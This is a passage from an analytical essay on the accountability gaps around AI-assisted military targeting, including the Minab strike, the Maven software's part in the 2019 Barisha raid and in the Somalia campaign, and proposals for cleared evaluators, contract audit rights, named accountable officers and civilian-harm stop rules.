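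The separate investigation sent its findings to CENTCOM in April. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress the matter was "complex". In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. More than three weeks after the elections, it was still unpublished. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

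The secrecy also kept information from people inside the military. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a few officers, though it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. If the strikes came at a steady pace, well over half of the 13,000 targets that Maven helped to strike were hit after 11 March, by which time newspapers were reporting the problem with old data. Those commanders needed to know about the problem in case other entries in the database were equally out of date.

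Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. If nobody checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* for Antiwar.com, an outlet that campaigns against war. The mission concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the building without verifying it thoroughly. It called this recklessness, which is different from finding that commanders knew the building was a school. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

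The mission could show from public evidence how easy it was to identify the school. But recklessness also depends on what commanders knew and which warnings they received, and the best evidence of that is in CENTCOM's files. The mission also attributed to the United States an attack that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, but the United States denies carrying it out.

### A role that stayed hidden for seven years

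Investigators cannot ask for a program's logs if they don't know that anyone used it. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes how an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

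The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Before then, investigators would have asked about the pilots, the commander and the rules of engagement, but would have had no reason to ask what score the detector gave the vehicle or how often it mistook farm traffic for fighters.

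The detector may have correctly detected a vehicle. In that case, the fatal mistake was judging the people in it to be a threat. That judgement could have come from the commander, the way the software presented the vehicle, or both. Records from that night could help determine which.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi also looks for an effect across a whole campaign. By 2017 the United States had been conducting covert raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Its developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

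*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the Somalia analysis published by The Intercept, concludes that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. Reporting that harm increased after Maven's introduction is a weaker claim than saying that Maven caused the increase.

A comparison of totals before and after a change can mislead in several ways. Consider these invented figures for a campaign that doubles in size:

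| | Year before the software | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 30 | 60 |
| Civilian deaths | 6 | 9 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Civilian deaths rise by half, even though the average strike becomes less deadly. Both the total and the average matter. If the software made the extra strikes possible, the lower average would not help a family killed in one of them.

Other things can change around the time the military adopts new software. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules could increase civilian deaths whatever software the military used. The enemy might also have moved from open country into towns.

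The most serious gap is that outsiders do not know which strikes used the software. Suppose it assisted 20 of the 60 strikes in the second year. If three of the nine deaths occurred in those 20 strikes, the rate was 0.15 deaths per strike with or without the software. If all nine did, the rate was 0.45 with the software and zero without it. The public totals would be the same in both cases. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

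Small numbers make the problem worse, because one missile that hits a crowded house can account for a whole year's increase. The counts are also uncertain, because journalists may never hear about civilian deaths in remote areas, and the military may reject claims that researchers accept, as it did with Barakat's.

The military could remove much of this uncertainty by recording whether the software assisted each strike and giving the list to an analyst with security clearance. The analyst could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. This comparison would be imperfect because officers might use the software mainly in difficult cases, but it would be far better than comparing one year with another.

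For now, the analysis is more useful for challenging advocates' claims that AI makes targeting more precise than for proving harm. If civilian deaths in Somalia had fallen sharply after Maven arrived, advocates would probably have cited the drop as evidence, although the same objections would have applied.

### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Marijan accepts that too much openness about how a system works could help an enemy corrupt its data or interfere with it. States also fear losing a technical advantage to rivals. Democracies tend to disclose more than authoritarian governments, so they may give away information and receive little in return.

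A detailed report on Minab could do this kind of damage. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. If it learned which entries in the target database were old and how often satellites photographed each site, it could move equipment into buildings that the database listed as civilian. Investigators may also need confidentiality to get honest answers, because a junior analyst is more likely to admit she skipped a check if her name will not be published.

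These reasons apply to particular details and do not justify withholding everything. The senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat. Neither needs to include satellite schedules or the names of witnesses. Newspapers had already reported the main cause by 11 March, so Iran knew about it. Bloomberg's account of the October delay concerned an election, which has no obvious connection to military secrets.

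Governments have publicly explained similar mistakes before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director told a congressional committee that year that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin". He could admit this weakness without revealing other targets.

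Marijan also notes that some states have disclosed how many nuclear warheads and delivery systems they have without having to publish their designs. A military could similarly publish how many strikes its targeting software assisted, how many of those strikes were later assessed, and how many of the assessed strikes harmed civilians. An enemy would learn little from these figures about how to deceive the software.

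### Cleared independent evaluators

A security-cleared evaluator from outside the chain of command could inspect the logs, question staff and test the software in the military's secure rooms, then publish a report with the sensitive details removed. This would answer the main objection to wider access, because the raw data would stay in those rooms.

Some of the most useful work would not involve AI. For example, she could draw 200 entries at random from the target database and compare each with a recent image. If ten were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 percent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9 percent. The military could learn this before a war rather than after a missile hits a school.

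Minab shows that an independent investigator is not enough if the organisation under investigation controls the report. The general came from outside CENTCOM but sent the findings to it, and months passed. An evaluator would need the right to send her report to Congress as well. The law could also set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, for an unclassified summary. The Pentagon could ask for more time but would have to explain why to a congressional committee.

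Evaluators would also need protection from dismissal. An official who has seen the DIA's director lose his job after an unwelcome assessment may hesitate to write one. Fixed terms and a budget outside the defence secretary's control would help. Finding suitable people may be harder, because few understand both machine learning and targeting, and many of those few work for the armed forces or their suppliers.

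### Contract terms

Governments have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. They could require the supplier to give cleared evaluators access to the code, weights, training data and test results, and promise in return not to pass these to competitors. Buying access rights after a disaster would be slower and more expensive, and the supplier could refuse.

Contracts should also state who checks what. If CENTCOM's staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence and Palantir considered that someone else's responsibility, a clause could have exposed the disagreement before the war. It might require the software to display the date of the newest image supporting each target and to block approval of a fixed target if that image is more than a year old. Officers could override the block but would have to record why.

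Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. The same is likely true of access for auditors. If a military does ask, some suppliers might raise their prices or decline to bid, particularly those whose model is their main asset. A large customer such as the Pentagon can probably insist, while a small country that buys finished software may have to accept whatever access the supplier offers.

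A contract could also require the military to tell a few vendor employees with security clearances when the vendor's product was involved in a serious mistake. If Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude contributed to a strike that killed children, it cannot look for the fault or warn other users.

### A named accountable officer

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement. The Minab case supports their proposal, because CENTCOM, the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images all had some part in checking the target, and many officers shared responsibility for verifying the data. When responsibility is shared this way, each can reasonably believe that another has done the work.

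But naming one person could be unfair, because the officer who approved the coordinates may never have had access to the tool that contained the 2019 note. Punishing that officer also wouldn't move the note to the right tool or update the database.

It would be better to name several people in advance, each with the power to fix one part of the problem. One officer could answer for the age of the entries in the target database, another for how the software may be used, and the commander for the decision to strike. Each would need authority to stop the process. Otherwise, an officer responsible for the database could be blamed for a strike based on a ten-year-old entry without having had the power to block it.

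### A pause and audit after grave harm

Hudson's opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, describes another missing safeguard. If a strike killed many civilians, a stop rule would automatically halt similar strikes until someone had found and corrected the likely cause.

Stopping every use of Maven would be excessive, since the military also uses it to manage supplies and track friendly troops. After Minab, a narrower rule could have suspended attacks on fixed targets whose newest image was more than a year old. Officers could have lifted the suspension for each target once they had checked a recent image of it. Attacks on missile launchers about to fire could have continued.

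Even a narrow pause would let some targets escape, and soldiers might die in attacks that an earlier strike would have prevented. An enemy could also invent civilian deaths, or place weapons beside a school hoping to trigger a pause. An enemy's statement alone should therefore not trigger one, but credible evidence from more than one source could, such as verified video and satellite images that agree. Journalists had both kinds of evidence within days of the strike on Minab.

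If the pause began only when the military confirmed its own mistake, commanders would have a strong reason to delay confirmation. An outside evaluator should therefore decide whether the evidence meets the threshold. The evaluator would sometimes be wrong, and commanders would object to giving a civilian any power over wartime operations. Congress could limit that power to a short period, perhaps 72 hours, after which the defence secretary could resume the strikes by signing a written explanation. That would leave the final decision with the government but create a dated record of who made it and what they knew.
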